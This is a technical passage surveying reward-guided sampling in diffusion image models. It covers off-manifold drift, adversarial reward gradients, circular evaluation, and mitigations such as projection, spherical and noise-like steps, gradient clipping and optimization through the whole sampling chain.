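for some function m. If M is the matrix of derivatives of m, the Jacobian is AMAᵀ, and the push for a reward gradient g is AMᵀAᵀg. The A on the left puts this push in the subspace whatever g is. The result holds for any distribution on the subspace. For raw gradients, Guo and colleagues prove the opposite in a special case: with a reward perpendicular to the subspace and a particular noise schedule, the drift is at least proportional to the minimum guidance strength.

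A learned denoiser satisfies the theorem only approximately. Its training loss penalizes prediction errors but does not directly constrain the derivatives, and it barely constrains the denoiser at states that only guidance reaches. Guo and colleagues tested this on a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, using a denoiser with 14.8 million parameters. Backpropagating through the denoiser kept samples much closer to the subspace than applying g directly. When they then fine-tuned the denoiser on its own guided samples, samples drifted farther from the subspace with both kinds of guidance.

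The theorem does not cover curved sets, and realistic images presumably form one. Even a perfect Jacobian only gives a direction along the surface at one point, and a straight step in that direction leaves the surface. On a circle of radius 1, a step of length 0.3 along the tangent ends about 4 percent outside the circle.

A sample can also stay on the manifold and be very improbable. In the line example, the reward is linear, so the plug-in estimate is exact. At λ = 10, guidance with this estimate produces samples that are on the line but centered at 10, ten standard deviations from the middle of the data. Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they guided Stable Diffusion with an image classifier whose last layer they had replaced with random weights. As the reward rose, photographs with detailed backgrounds turned into abstract, stylized pictures. The random reward didn't represent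 any intended goal, so this result shows only how far a high reward can take samples from the model's usual output.

### Low loss on the wrong image

Shen and colleagues' guarantee that guidance lowers the loss is vacuous for data that lie exactly on a subspace, because the smallest variance is then zero. The loss does fall in practice, but a lower loss does not necessarily mean a better picture.

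Shen and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier to guide an ImageNet diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird". For reference, they also computed the classifier's loss on 100 real photographs of that class. During guidance, the loss fell to a low level both in a run that produced the right image and in one that didn't. They attribute the failure to adversarial gradients, which change a network's output without visibly changing the image.

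They argue that noise training makes such gradients less likely because it smooths the loss. Let ℓ be any loss with values between −C and C, and let ℓ̄(x) = E[ℓ(x + σ_t ε)] be its average over Gaussian noise. Then

|ℓ̄(x) − ℓ̄(y)| ≤ (C/σ_t) √(2/π) ‖x − y‖.

A function with a bound of this form is called Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds a fixed value. The original ℓ may be arbitrarily steep or even jump. The proof moves the derivative from ℓ to the Gaussian density, which gives

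∇ℓ̄(x) = E[ℓ(x + σ_t ε) ε] / σ_t.

The size of ℓ is at most C, and the average size of ε in any one direction is √(2/π). The ripple 0.01 sin(1000x) from an earlier example has a slope of up to 10, but averaging it over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies its height by e⁻⁵⁰.

This protection weakens as sampling proceeds. With C = 1, the slope can be at most 0.8 when σ_t = 1, but the limit rises to 80 when σ_t = 0.01. The proposition also requires a bounded loss, and a negative log-probability is unbounded. The result applies only loosely to a classifier trained on noisy images, because such a classifier learns its own function instead of averaging an ordinary classifier's loss.

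Shen and colleagues compared gradients from real classifiers by starting from random backgrounds and taking 1,000 gradient steps toward the classes "cock" and "goldfinch", without a diffusion model. A classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks produced the most vivid images, and the noise-trained classifier also produced pictures that resembled the birds. The ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognizable. The noise-trained classifier had an advantage because its noise-level input fell gradually over the 1,000 steps, which favors broad shapes first and details later. Two classes are a small sample, but the ranking is consistent with the human preference for robust-classifier guidance reported earlier.

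Rough gradients can also cause drift through the sampler's discretization error. Shen and colleagues prove a bound on this error for DDIM that grows with the Lipschitz constant of the predicted noise and guidance combined. Guidance from an ordinary classifier may therefore need more sampling steps than guidance from a noise-trained one to reach the same sampling accuracy.

### Predicted and true reward

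Reward hacking is hard to measure because the quality that users care about usually has no formula. In *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing a true reward. It was a ResNet-18 classifier with a random last layer, which happened to favor colorful natural scenes over dull ones. They scored small CIFAR-10 images with this network, added a little noise to the scores, and trained a second network to predict the noisy scores from noisy images. They used only the second network to guide Stable Diffusion.

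Li and colleagues guided sampling with the gradient of −(y − μ(x_t))²/(2s²), where μ is the predicted reward, y is a target value and 1/s² sets the strength. They tried targets from 1 to 16 at five strengths, with 100 images per combination. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between it and the true reward. The images became more colorful and then visibly worse. The gap cannot come from scoring the clean-image estimate, because the guiding network took the noisy state as input. Part of it may come from training that network on CIFAR-10, whose images differ even from Stable Diffusion's unguided images.

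The gap between predicted and true reward can widen even without sampling error. Suppose that, among the model's ordinary samples, the true reward and the predictor's error are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances 1 and v. Tilting the distribution by exp(λ × predicted reward) raises the average true reward by λ and the average error by λv. With v = 0.25, a fifth of every gain in predicted reward is error, even if all the samples look realistic. The average true reward keeps rising with λ in this example. It can fall only if the errors grow faster at the extremes or if the samples incur some other penalty.

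Li and colleagues built such a penalty into a synthetic test, where the true reward dropped by five times the squared distance from a subspace. The average true reward followed the target at first, then declined as the samples moved off the subspace and away from the training distribution. In simulated robot locomotion, the return fell once the target exceeded 320, although the theoretical maximum was 400. Both tests used diffusion models trained to take the target reward as an input, so aiming for too high a reward can also worsen results in methods other than gradient guidance.

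### Noise, velocity or clean image

What a denoiser predicts may affect how easily guided samples drift from the data distribution. Lee and Lee compared networks that predict noise, velocity or the clean image. In flow-matching notation, where t is the share of noise, converting the output to a clean-image estimate multiplies the network's error by t/(1 − t) for noise, t for velocity and 1 for the clean image. At t = 0.95, these factors are 19, 0.95 and 1.

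The factors multiply different errors, so the result depends on both. At high noise, x_t is almost pure noise, which makes the noise easy to predict. If the error in the predicted noise shrank in proportion to 1 − t, the large factor would do no harm. But Lee and Lee cite evidence that this error does not shrink to zero, and argue that predicting noise is harder in high dimensions because noise varies in every direction while clean images vary in few.

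Their controlled test uses data near two crossing lines in a plane, placed inside a space of D dimensions. For each D they trained three networks that differed only in what they predicted, and guided samples toward one line with a classifier. A sample counts as on the line if its distance from the line is within a limit that 95 percent of real samples meet:

| Network predicts | On the line, D = 2 | D = 32 | D = 128 | D = 512 | Classified correctly, D = 512 |
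|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.8% | 58.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% | 56.6% |
| Velocity | 96.2% | 91.9% | 43.7% | 21.5% | 87.3% |
| Clean image | 100% | 100% | 72.4% | 93.3% | 100% |

The ordering is clear, but the figures for D = 512 probably exaggerate the role of guidance. The networks' hidden layers are only 256 units wide, too narrow to carry 512 independent noise values, so predicting noise or velocity would probably work poorly at that size even without guidance. Lee and Lee also measure distance after projecting each sample back onto the plane, which hides drift in the other 510 dimensions.

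The image benchmark covers 143 bird species that belong to 30 broader ImageNet classes. Classifier-free guidance selects the broader class, and the gradient of a species classifier selects the species. A different classifier measures accuracy on 9,152 images per setting. The main measure, Child FID, compares the guided images with bird photographs. Ordinary FID against all of ImageNet can rise when guidance succeeds, because pictures of one species are less varied than ImageNet. Child FID should fall when guidance succeeds and rise if the images deteriorate.

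| Model | Predicts | Works on | Child FID, no species guidance | At about 26.6% accuracy | Lowest | At strongest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | Noise | Latents | 42.8 | 38.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| SiT-XL | Velocity | Latents | 41.6 | 34.7 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| PixelFlow | Velocity | Pixels | 44.1 | not reached | 36.2 | 47.7 |
| JiT-H | Clean image | Pixels | 41.0 | 32.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 |

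At equal accuracy, JiT-H leads DiT by about 5 points, but 1.8 of those points were there before species guidance. The cleanest comparison is between DiT and SiT, which share an architecture and a latent space, and it favors predicting velocity over predicting noise. No comparison on images isolates clean-image prediction as well, because JiT-H and PixelFlow both work on pixels but differ in design. Each setting also used only one random seed. A JiT with 131 million parameters reached a Child FID of 31.3, better than the much larger DiT and SiT, so model size does not explain JiT's lead. JiT-H also did best on a second benchmark, with 34 butterfly species.

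Lee and Lee treat the rise in PixelFlow's Child FID at strong guidance as evidence that the prediction target is decisive, and they write that JiT's Child FID keeps falling. In their full results, however, all three sizes of JiT get worse at the strongest setting, though by much less than PixelFlow. DiT's Child FID never rose, but its samples lacked variety. At strong guidance, its birds shared poses and dark backgrounds, even though its species accuracy of 29.6 percent was the highest of any model.

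### What each test misses

Scoring a sample with the same reward that guided it can't show whether guidance exploited that reward. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods and found a high risk of this circular evaluation in at least four, including FreeDoM.

A held-out reward is a better test if its errors differ from those of the guiding reward. Two networks with similar training can overrate the same patterns, as GLIDE's CLIP scores suggested. Shen and colleagues guided with one CLIP model and evaluated with a larger one, which catches flaws peculiar to the first model but may miss those common to both. A held-out reward also can't detect damage to qualities that neither reward measures. In Lee and Lee's style-transfer test, the distance between DiT's images and the wanted style, measured by a second CLIP model, fell from 5.85 to 5.30, but the share of images that another classifier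 assigned to their original ImageNet class dropped from 89 to 1.5 percent.

The line experiment shows a similar weakness in accuracy measures. The classifier accepted 87 percent of the velocity network's samples at D = 512, although only 21.5 percent were on the line. A classifier divides the whole space into classes, so it also labels points far from any real sample.

FID can detect damage that a classifier misses, but it scores a whole collection of images and depends on the reference set. Child FID pools all the species, so swapping the goldfinches and penguins would leave it unchanged. Its reference set contains about 90,000 photographs from 525 species, cropped so that the bird fills at least half the frame. Guidance could therefore improve the score just by producing closer views. Small samples also add noise, and most papers in the survey computed FID from 1,000 to 2,048 images, far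 below the recommended 50,000.

Precision measures realism and recall measures variety, but only two of the 17 papers reported them. On the bird benchmark, DiT had higher precision than JiT-H, but its recall stayed below about 0.49, while JiT-H's reached 0.59. A test of realism alone would have favored DiT. The reward-tilted distribution is often narrower than the model's own, so some loss of variety is correct. The plug-in estimate can reduce variety further by concentrating samples too tightly, and recall cannot distinguish this excess loss from the correct loss unless the target distribution is known.

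Human raters can notice a missing subject or a strange texture that every network overlooks. But they usually see only one or two images at a time, so they may approve a hundred images of birds without noticing that every bird has the same pose. Their ratings also depend on the question they are asked, so raters who judge only how well an image matches its caption may overlook that it no longer looks real.

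## Methods that keep guided samples realistic

Weakening the guidance is the simplest way to keep samples realistic, but it also lowers their reward. Reward damping and self-recurrence, described earlier, partly avoid this tradeoff. Other methods restrict where the sampler can step, make the reward gradient resemble noise, or make the reward harder to exploit.

### Projecting the clean-image estimate

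He, Murata and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (MPGD), address off-manifold drift with an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder D turns a code back into an image. One guided step runs as follows:

1. Run the denoiser and compute the clean-image estimate x̂_0.
2. Move it up the reward: x̂_0' = x̂_0 + c_t ∇r(x̂_0), with the gradient taken with respect to x̂_0 and c_t a step size.
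3. Encode and decode the result: x̂_0'' = D(E(x̂_0')).
4. Take the DDIM step with the new estimate and the old noise prediction: x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} x̂_0'' + √(σ_{t−1}² − s_t²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + s_t z.

MPGD keeps the old noise prediction after the edit, so the edit moves the state much further than it would if the noise were adjusted to match. In a step from ᾱ_t = 0.50 to 0.52, MPGD moves the state by 72 percent of the edit. Backward guidance in Universal Guidance, which does adjust the noise, moves it by only 2.8 percent of the edit.

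A variant called MPGD-Z encodes x̂_0, takes the gradient with respect to the code, and then decodes. Latent diffusion models already work on codes, so they need no separate projection. No version backpropagates through the denoiser. He et al. report speedups of up to 3.8 times over their baselines with the same number of steps.

In the earlier example, where all clean samples lie on the horizontal axis and the reward gradient is (1, 1), line 2 moves the estimate up and to the right. An autoencoder for these data would store only the horizontal coordinate, so line 3 puts the estimate back on the axis but keeps the move to the right. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) points out that MPGD's guarantees assume a perfect autoencoder and data on a linear subspace, as in this example.

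Real autoencoders reproduce realistic images well, but they can also output unrealistic ones. VQGAN+CLIP, for example, optimized an autoencoder's code and still needed random crops and a penalty to suppress stray texture. Like the denoiser Jacobian, projection removes movement away from realistic images, but unlike the Jacobian, it does not favor directions in which the clean image is still uncertain.

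In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, MPGD-Z often guided more weakly than FreeDoM, which backpropagates through the denoiser. Both methods guided a face model toward 1,000 targets of each kind, without repeated steps:

| Target | Distance from target, FreeDoM | Distance, MPGD-Z | FID, FreeDoM | FID, MPGD-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1,657 | 1,976 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| Sketch | 34.2 | 37.2 | 52.2 | 54.2 |
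| Caption | 11.2 | 10.8 | 46.1 | 42.5 |

With segmentation maps and sketches, MPGD-Z weakened guidance, leaving samples 19 and 9 percent farther from the target, respectively, without improving realism, as measured by FID. With captions, it did better on both measures. On ImageNet, its CLIP score was 25.1, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM, and its images tended to leave out parts of the prompt.

Projection has clearer support in image restoration, where the true image is available for comparison. *Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems* (2024) projects the gradient instead of the image. It treats the current noisy state as a matrix, finds the row and column patterns that account for most of it, and discards the part of the gradient that does not fit them. The paper proves that for small steps this keeps the state closer to the manifold, provided that these patterns approximate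 the manifold's tangent directions, which is hard to ensure.

*Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) tests its projection step by removing it. In all 24 restoration settings, the version with projection came closer to the original image. The average gain was 2.47 decibels, or 43 percent less squared error, and LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, fell by 38 percent. The largest gains came from filling in missing regions and enlarging small pictures, where the measurement leaves much of the image undetermined. Guidance never used the original image, so these are independent measures of quality. They do not show whether projection would keep a preference model from scoring an odd but realistic picture too highly.

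### Keeping the step as long as noise

*Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced spherical Gaussian guidance (DSG), which limits the step without an autoencoder. An ordinary random step is x_{t−1} = μ_t + s_t z, where μ_t is the mean without guidance and z is Gaussian noise. In N dimensions, the length of z is usually very close to √N, so ordinary steps land very close to a sphere of radius √N s_t around μ_t.

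DSG looks for the point on this sphere that raises the reward most, treating the reward as linear. The answer is to go the full radius along the reward gradient g_t:

x_{t−1} = μ_t + √N s_t g_t / ‖g_t‖.

This would remove all randomness from the step, so in practice DSG mixes the gradient with noise, using a weight w between 0 and 1, and rescales the result to the same radius:

d = (1 − w) z + w √N g_t / ‖g_t‖,

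x_{t−1} = μ_t + √N s_t d / ‖d‖.

The rule takes a few lines of code and, according to Yang and colleagues, almost no extra computation. It allows larger guidance steps, which they say on their project page reduce sampling time. DSG does not require a linear manifold, because the sphere comes from the noise rather than the data. However, the sampler must add random noise, because when s_t = 0 the sphere shrinks to a point and guidance cannot change the step.

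A DSG step can have the same length as ordinary noise and still be atypical, because too much of it lies along the reward gradient. Ordinary noise has a component of about s_t along any fixed direction. With N = 16,384, DSG's step has a component along the reward gradient of about 14 s_t when w = 0.1 and 128 s_t when w = 1. If the gradient contains a visible pattern, the sampler adds that pattern to the state far more strongly than ordinary noise ever would.

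Normalizing the gradient also discards its magnitude, so a nearly flat reward affects the step as much as a steep one, even if its small gradient is meaningless. Thus w does not correspond to the λ of the reward-tilted distribution. DSG helps limit drift by restricting the size of each step, but it does not correct a reward gradient that points in the wrong direction.

### Putting the gradient into the noise

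NoiseTilt, the method of Hwang and colleagues, starts from the same observation but asks that the guided step resemble noise in more than its length. Take any step and measure its perturbation in units of the noise:

η = (x_{t−1} − μ_t)/s_t.

In ordinary sampling η is z, which is standard Gaussian. DPS adds ζ_t g_t to the mean, so substituting its step gives

η = z + (ζ_t/s_t) g_t.

The mean of η is no longer zero, and its expected squared length is now N + ζ_t²‖g_t‖²/s_t². Hwang and colleagues conclude that η is no longer the kind of Gaussian noise the pretrained sampler assumes, and that repeated shifts move the state into regions the denoiser was not trained on.

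This argument does not show that every shift in the mean is harmful. Given x_t, the perturbation is still Gaussian with the right variance, and only its mean has moved. Exact guidance also moves the mean, by s_t ∇log h_{t−1} in these units, and it samples the reward-tilted distribution. A shift is therefore harmful only if it is too large or points the wrong way. Both problems are common with plug-in estimates.

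NoiseTilt keeps μ_t and replaces z with

√ρ w_t + √(1 − ρ) z,

where w_t is the reward gradient after a "whitening" operation and ρ sets the strength. If w_t were independent Gaussian noise, the mixture would be exactly standard Gaussian, because the variances ρ and 1 − ρ add up to 1. But w_t is a fixed function of x_t. Given x_t, the step has its mean shifted by s_t√ρ w_t and its variance reduced by a factor of 1 − ρ. NoiseTilt is thus also a mean shift, but one that looks like noise. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting step does not match the pretrained one exactly.

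Whitening the gradient contributes most to keeping guided samples realistic. A simple version would correct only the gradient's histogram, ignoring where the values are. It would sort all N numbers of the gradient and move each into the range expected for its rank in a Gaussian sample. With 65,536 numbers, as in the latents of the generator FLUX, the 99.99 percent range for the middle rank is only 0.038 wide. However, even a perfect Gaussian histogram doesn't ensure that the gradient looks like noise, since a smooth ramp from dark to light could have one too.

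The actual operator therefore works on small tiles:

1. Divide the numbers into tiles, for example of 2×2, and sort the numbers within each tile.
2. Take the smallest number from every tile and sort these across tiles. Do the same for the second smallest, and so on.
3. Clip each number to the 99.99 percent range for its pair of ranks, then undo both sorts.

In the smooth ramp, neighboring numbers are nearly equal, so the median of the tile minimums is about 0, whereas in noise the smallest of four numbers has a median of about −1. Clipping forces the tiles to contain a realistic spread of values. The operator applies the same procedure to the mean and spread of each tile, then repeats it on the Fourier transform and on mixtures of the numbers, where regular patterns are easier to find. It leaves real Gaussian noise almost unchanged.

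Whitening discards much of the gradient, but in high dimensions even weak alignment with the gradient can shift the noise substantially along it. Suppose w_t has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the gradient. With N = 65,536, w_t has length 256, so its component along the gradient is 25.6. At ρ = 0.01, the guided noise has an average component of 2.56 along the gradient, about what one would get by drawing 26 noise samples and keeping the best. At ρ = 0.1, the average component is 8.1, and matching that by search would take about 10¹⁴ samples. In the experiments below, ρ is 0.5 for counting and video and 0.3 for the other tasks unless stated otherwise.

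### What NoiseTilt gains

Hwang and colleagues guided FLUX with an aesthetic score on 45 prompts about animals, using 25 sampling steps. The budget counts denoiser calls. SVDD tries 20 candidates at each step and keeps the best, while DPS makes 20 complete images and keeps the best. VQAScore measures whether a question-answering model finds the prompt's content in the picture. Only the aesthetic score guided sampling:

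| Method | Denoiser calls | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 25 | 6.03 | 0.276 | 1.05 | 0.964 |
| No guidance, best of 20 | 500 | 6.73 | 0.289 | 1.14 | 0.960 |
| DPS, best of 20 | 500 | 6.76 | 0.286 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| SVDD | 500 | 7.14 | 0.281 | 1.03 | 0.951 |
| NoiseTilt, ρ = 0.01 | 25 | 6.51 | 0.298 | 1.28 | 0.972 |
| NoiseTilt, ρ = 0.3 | 25 | 7.45 | 0.293 | 1.26 | 0.973 |
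| NoiseTilt, ρ = 1 | 25 | 7.76 | 0.279 | 0.96 | 0.949 |
| NoiseTilt, length only | 25 | 7.10 | 0.279 | 0.89 | 0.956 |

With 25 calls, NoiseTilt beats the best 500-call baseline, SVDD, on the aesthetic score and on all three held-out scores in the table. These counts omit backward passes, so the twentyfold difference overstates the saving. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, NoiseTilt's 25 guided steps use as much denoiser time as 75 calls, and the saving is closer to sevenfold. Whitening adds about 8 percent to the time of a guided step on FLUX and 2 percent on the video generator Wan2.1.

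DPS is a weak baseline here. The best of 20 DPS images scores almost the same as the best of 20 unguided images, so the DPS gradient evidently contributed very little at the guidance strength used. A comparison at several strengths would show whether NoiseTilt gives better held-out scores than DPS at the same aesthetic score.

Nearly all of the improvement in held-out scores over no guidance is already present at ρ = 0.01, where guidance is weakest, and HPSv2 and ImageReward are far lower at ρ = 1. Some other difference between the samplers may therefore account for part of the improvement. Increasing ρ from 0.01 to 0.3 did raise the aesthetic score by nearly a point, with little loss in the other scores.

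The method in the last row rescales the gradient to length √N instead of whitening it, which makes the update almost identical to DSG's with w = 0.4. The aesthetic score still rises to 7.10, but ImageReward falls below its unguided value. Hwang and colleagues did not run DSG itself, and a smaller w might do less damage, but the result indicates that the right length alone does not keep samples realistic.

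With PickScore as the reward and harder prompts, NoiseTilt again beat SVDD on the target score with 25 calls, 0.222 to 0.220. Three of its four held-out scores were now lower than SVDD's, including ImageReward at 0.53 against 0.76, but all four were above the unguided values. On a second generator, Z-Image, guidance raised the aesthetic score from 5.76 to 7.35 and barely changed the held-out scores. Target scores were high in all of these tests, but the advantage over search on held-out scores depended on the reward.

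A test on counting shows that noise-like steps do not prevent reward hacking. The prompts asked for a given number of objects, up to 90. One counting network supplied the reward, and Hwang and colleagues checked the results with another. Without guidance, the reward network's loss was 16.4 and the second counter found an average error of 16.7 objects, so the two roughly agreed. After guidance with a 1,000-call budget, the loss was 0.045, which suggests nearly perfect counts, but the second counter still found an average error of 2.3 and a correct count in only 15 of 40 pictures. The next-best method got 12 right. Most of the improvement was real, but the second counter did not confirm the last part of it.

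For video, NoiseTilt raised the guiding reward from −0.40 to 3.47, compared with −0.13 for DPS, while six held-out measures of motion, appearance and consistency stayed almost the same. FreeDoM raised the reward less and lost much of the movement, with its dynamic motion score falling from 0.93 to 0.69. The benefit of NoiseTilt's higher reward to viewers is less clear, since none of the six measures improved much.

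### Rewards that are harder to exploit

If the reward gradient is misleading, limiting the step size only makes the sample degrade more slowly. Adversarial training gives a classifier better gradients. For each training image, an inner loop searches for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it, and the classifier is then trained to label the changed image correctly.

A simple example shows why the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier look like the target class. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels has independent noise of standard deviation 1 and is on average 0.05 brighter in pictures of one class and 0.05 darker in pictures of the other. The difference is invisible, but the sum of all pixels is on average five standard deviations above zero for one class and five below for the other. An ordinary classifier can use this pattern to be almost always right, and its gradient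 then consists of faint changes spread over the whole image. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can reverse the pattern, so a classifier trained against such attacks has to rely on features too large for the attacker to cancel, such as the color of a bird's head. Its gradient therefore changes those features.

Adversarial training helps with both failures because the classifier's gradient then contains fewer invisible patterns and follows features that people also use. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* reports improvements in FID and human preferences, which are useful evidence because the guiding classifier computes neither. However, each training update requires several extra passes to find the attack, and robust classifiers tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. The approach also doesn't help with a preference model already trained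 without attacks.

A denoised classifier needs no such training. It adds noise to an image, removes it with a denoiser and classifies the result, usually averaging over several noise draws. The noise masks faint adversarial patterns, and the denoiser produces an image that an ordinary classifier can recognize. When the classifier is used for guidance, the gradient has to pass through another denoiser run for every draw.

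Random augmentation needs less computation. Shen and colleagues shift, resize and recolor the clean-image estimate or cut pieces out of it, then average the reward gradient over the changed versions, much as VQGAN+CLIP did with its crops. They argue that smoothing with Gaussian noise would take an impractical number of noisy copies in high dimensions, while shifts and color changes vary only a few quantities. With ten versions, the reward model runs ten times per step, but the averaged gradient needs to pass through the denoiser only once.

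This has limited theoretical support. Shen and colleagues prove that adding random noise with density p to the input of a loss bounded by C limits its slope to C∫‖∇p‖. For Gaussian noise added to an input of 16,384 numbers, this bound is about 160 times looser than the one they prove specifically for Gaussian noise. Strictly, the result does not cover shifts and crops, because they do not add noise with a density over all pixel values.

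Shen and colleagues also added augmentation to their test of following a classifier's gradient from a random background. With the ordinary ResNet-50, averaging over ten augmentations made the target birds' color and shape appear. This is the only test of augmentation alone, and it covers two classes. On faces, augmentation and the new step size together lowered FID relative to FreeDoM, from 38.7 to 33.3 for segmentation maps, from 52.2 to 41.3 for sketches and from 46.1 to 41.3 for captions. The guiding networks do not compute FID, so the gain is not just a higher target reward, but the experiment does not separate the effect of augmentation from that of the step size.

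Augmentation can also weaken guidance. Random recoloring blurs the signal from a reward that depends on color, as do random shifts when the reward depends on an object's position. Shen and colleagues left augmentation out of their human-motion tests because they computed that reward with a formula, so there was no network with adversarial gradients to smooth.

Reward ensembles combine several models that score the same quality, on the assumption that they make different mistakes. In the earlier Gaussian example, a fifth of every gain in predicted reward was error. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance from 0.25 to 0.0625 and the error's share of the gain to 6 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share is still 14 percent. Using the lowest of the four scores is stricter because a picture has to score well on every model, but one model that gives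 good pictures low scores can block guidance.

An ensemble multiplies the time and memory needed to compute the reward, but its members' gradients can be added before they pass through the denoiser, so the denoiser needs only one backward pass. In the experiment with crossed 7s, five classifiers removed more unwanted digits than one. This supports using an ensemble, although stronger guidance may explain part of the gain.

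### Clearer predictions and clipped gradients

A reward model also makes fewer mistakes if it is never given blurry pictures. *ExpertGen* (Shi and Fu, 2025) guides face generation with networks that recognize identity, age or attributes such as a beard. It uses a latent consistency model, a diffusion model retrained to predict a finished image from any noise level. After 30 percent of the steps, its predictions were about as realistic as those of an ordinary model after 70 percent. Each prediction is one plausible picture instead of an average, so it avoids the double exposure described earlier, but it still doesn't account for the other possible pictures.

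Even these predictions are poor at first, so a text prompt describing the wanted attribute steers the noisiest fifth of the noise levels alone. After that, ExpertGen adds the reward gradient with every entry clipped to between −0.0005 and 0.0005. FaceScore, a separate model of face quality, gives a check on the images:

| Set-up | Accuracy, SD 1.5 | FaceScore, SD 1.5 | Accuracy, SDXL | FaceScore, SDXL |
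|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.3% | 4.34 | 72.0% | 4.99 |
| Guidance without the early prompt | 57.3% | 4.55 | 54.0% | 4.18 |
| Guidance after the early prompt | 78.5% | 3.71 | 70.3% | 4.00 |
| The same with clipping | 80.8% | 4.39 | 85.3% | 4.98 |

On SDXL, guidance without clipping produced worse and slightly less accurate pictures than the prompt alone. Clipping the gradient reversed both effects and takes almost no computation. A few very large gradient entries evidently caused most of the harm.

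The delay before guidance starts has to be short. In eight-step sampling, starting guidance at the first step reduced image quality, but starting it after the third step made it too weak to change the attribute reliably.

Shi and Fu also checked identity with two face recognizers that were not used for guidance. Similarity to the reference face was 0.59 when measured by the guiding network and 0.47 and 0.52 when measured by the other two, compared with 0.02 or less for prompts alone. Most of the gain therefore carries over to independent networks. But this check can't reveal biases that all the networks share. For example, guidance toward blonde hair often made the faces female, and another attribute classifier trained on similar photographs could score those faces just as highly as the guiding classifier did.

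## Differentiating through the whole sampling chain

A reward can also be optimized by running the sampler from the initial noise x_T to the final image x_0, scoring that image, and backpropagating through every denoising step to find how the noise should change. The noise is then updated and the sampler runs again. The reward model scores only finished images rather than predictions of them, but a plain backward pass needs a lot of memory, and every update requires another complete run.

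### The gradient as a product of steps

With the deterministic DDIM sampler, each state is a function of the previous one. Let A_t be the matrix of derivatives of x_{t−1} with respect to x_t, and let g be the reward's gradient at the finished image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the initial noise is

A_Tᵀ ⋯ A_2ᵀ A_1ᵀ g.

Differentiating the DDIM step and inserting the covariance formula for the denoiser Jacobian gives

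A_t = (σ_{t−1}/σ_t) I + c_t Cov[x_0 | x_t],

where c_t is a positive number that depends only on the noise schedule. Backpropagation multiplies from right to left. After it has applied A_tᵀ, it holds the gradient with respect to x_t, so the same backward pass also shows how to change any noise or control that the sampler adds along the way.

Backpropagation needs the activations (the network's intermediate results) from each step's denoiser run to multiply by that step's A_tᵀ. If one run stores M gigabytes, S steps store S × M. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues estimate the total at about a terabyte for 50 steps of a large model, or about 20 GB per step, in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023). DPS discards the activations after each guided step, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

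### Ways around the memory limit

Gradient checkpointing over a whole chain stores only the states x_t and reruns each step during the backward pass. For a 50-step chain in Stable Diffusion, the states take about 3 MB, at 64 KB per latent, and the backward pass needs 50 extra denoiser runs. Wallace and colleagues object that using checkpointing to hold memory constant multiplies the computation by the number of steps. Something like that happens if the program keeps only x_T, because recomputing every state from the start takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 denoiser runs.

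An invertible sampler does not even store the states, because it can recompute x_t from x_{t−1}. DDIM is only approximately invertible, since undoing a step requires the noise prediction at x_t, the very state the program is trying to recover. EDICT, an earlier method by Wallace, Gokul and Naik, solves this by running two coupled copies, x and y:

x' = a_t x_t + b_t ε_θ(y_t, t)

y' = a_t y_t + b_t ε_θ(x', t)

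x_{t−1} = p x' + (1 − p) y'

y_{t−1} = p y' + (1 − p) x_{t−1}

Here a_t and b_t are the coefficients of the DDIM step and p is 0.93. To invert the step, the program solves the last line for y' and then the third for x'. It then computes y_t from the second line and x_t from the first, and in both cases it already has the input the denoiser needs.

The adjoint equation does the same job in continuous time. If the sampler follows dx/dt = v(x, t), the gradient a of the final reward with respect to x_t obeys

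da/dt = −(∂v/∂x)ᵀ a.

A solver starts with a = g at the clean end and integrates toward the noise, recomputing x_t as it goes. With a finite number of steps, the recomputed path differs slightly from the original, so the gradient is approximate.

Truncation runs the backward pass through only the last few sampling steps. This saves time as well as memory, but the gradient never reaches x_T and can only adjust those last steps, when the layout of the picture is already fixed. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) mentions truncation for fine-tuning, where it does less harm because the same weights act at every step.

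The following counts for a 50-step sampler come from the algorithms:

| Procedure | Denoiser runs, forward | Denoiser runs, backward | Activations held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole image with DPS | 50 | 50 | 1 run |
| One noise update, everything stored | 50 | 50 | 50 runs |
| One noise update, checkpointing | 100 | 50 | 1 run |
| One noise update, EDICT | 200 | 100 | 1 run |

One gradient through the whole chain therefore takes little more time than generating one image with DPS. Optimization is slow because each update needs a new gradient. If a backward run takes as long as two forward runs, 50 updates with checkpointing take 67 times as long as generating one DPS image.

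### DOODL

Wallace and colleagues use EDICT in a method called DOODL (Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents). With Stable Diffusion 1.4, it works as follows:

1. Draw x_T, copy it to y_T and run 50 EDICT steps.
2. Take 16 random crops of each of the two output images and average their losses.
3. Backpropagate to the initial noise and clip every entry of the update to between −0.001 and 0.001.
4. Add 0.9 times the previous update and a little fresh noise, with variance 0.0001.
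5. Average the two copies, rescale the result to the length of the original x_T, and repeat.

The rescaling keeps the noise vector at a length the denoiser was trained on. The crops and the clipping serve the same purposes as in VQGAN+CLIP and ExpertGen.

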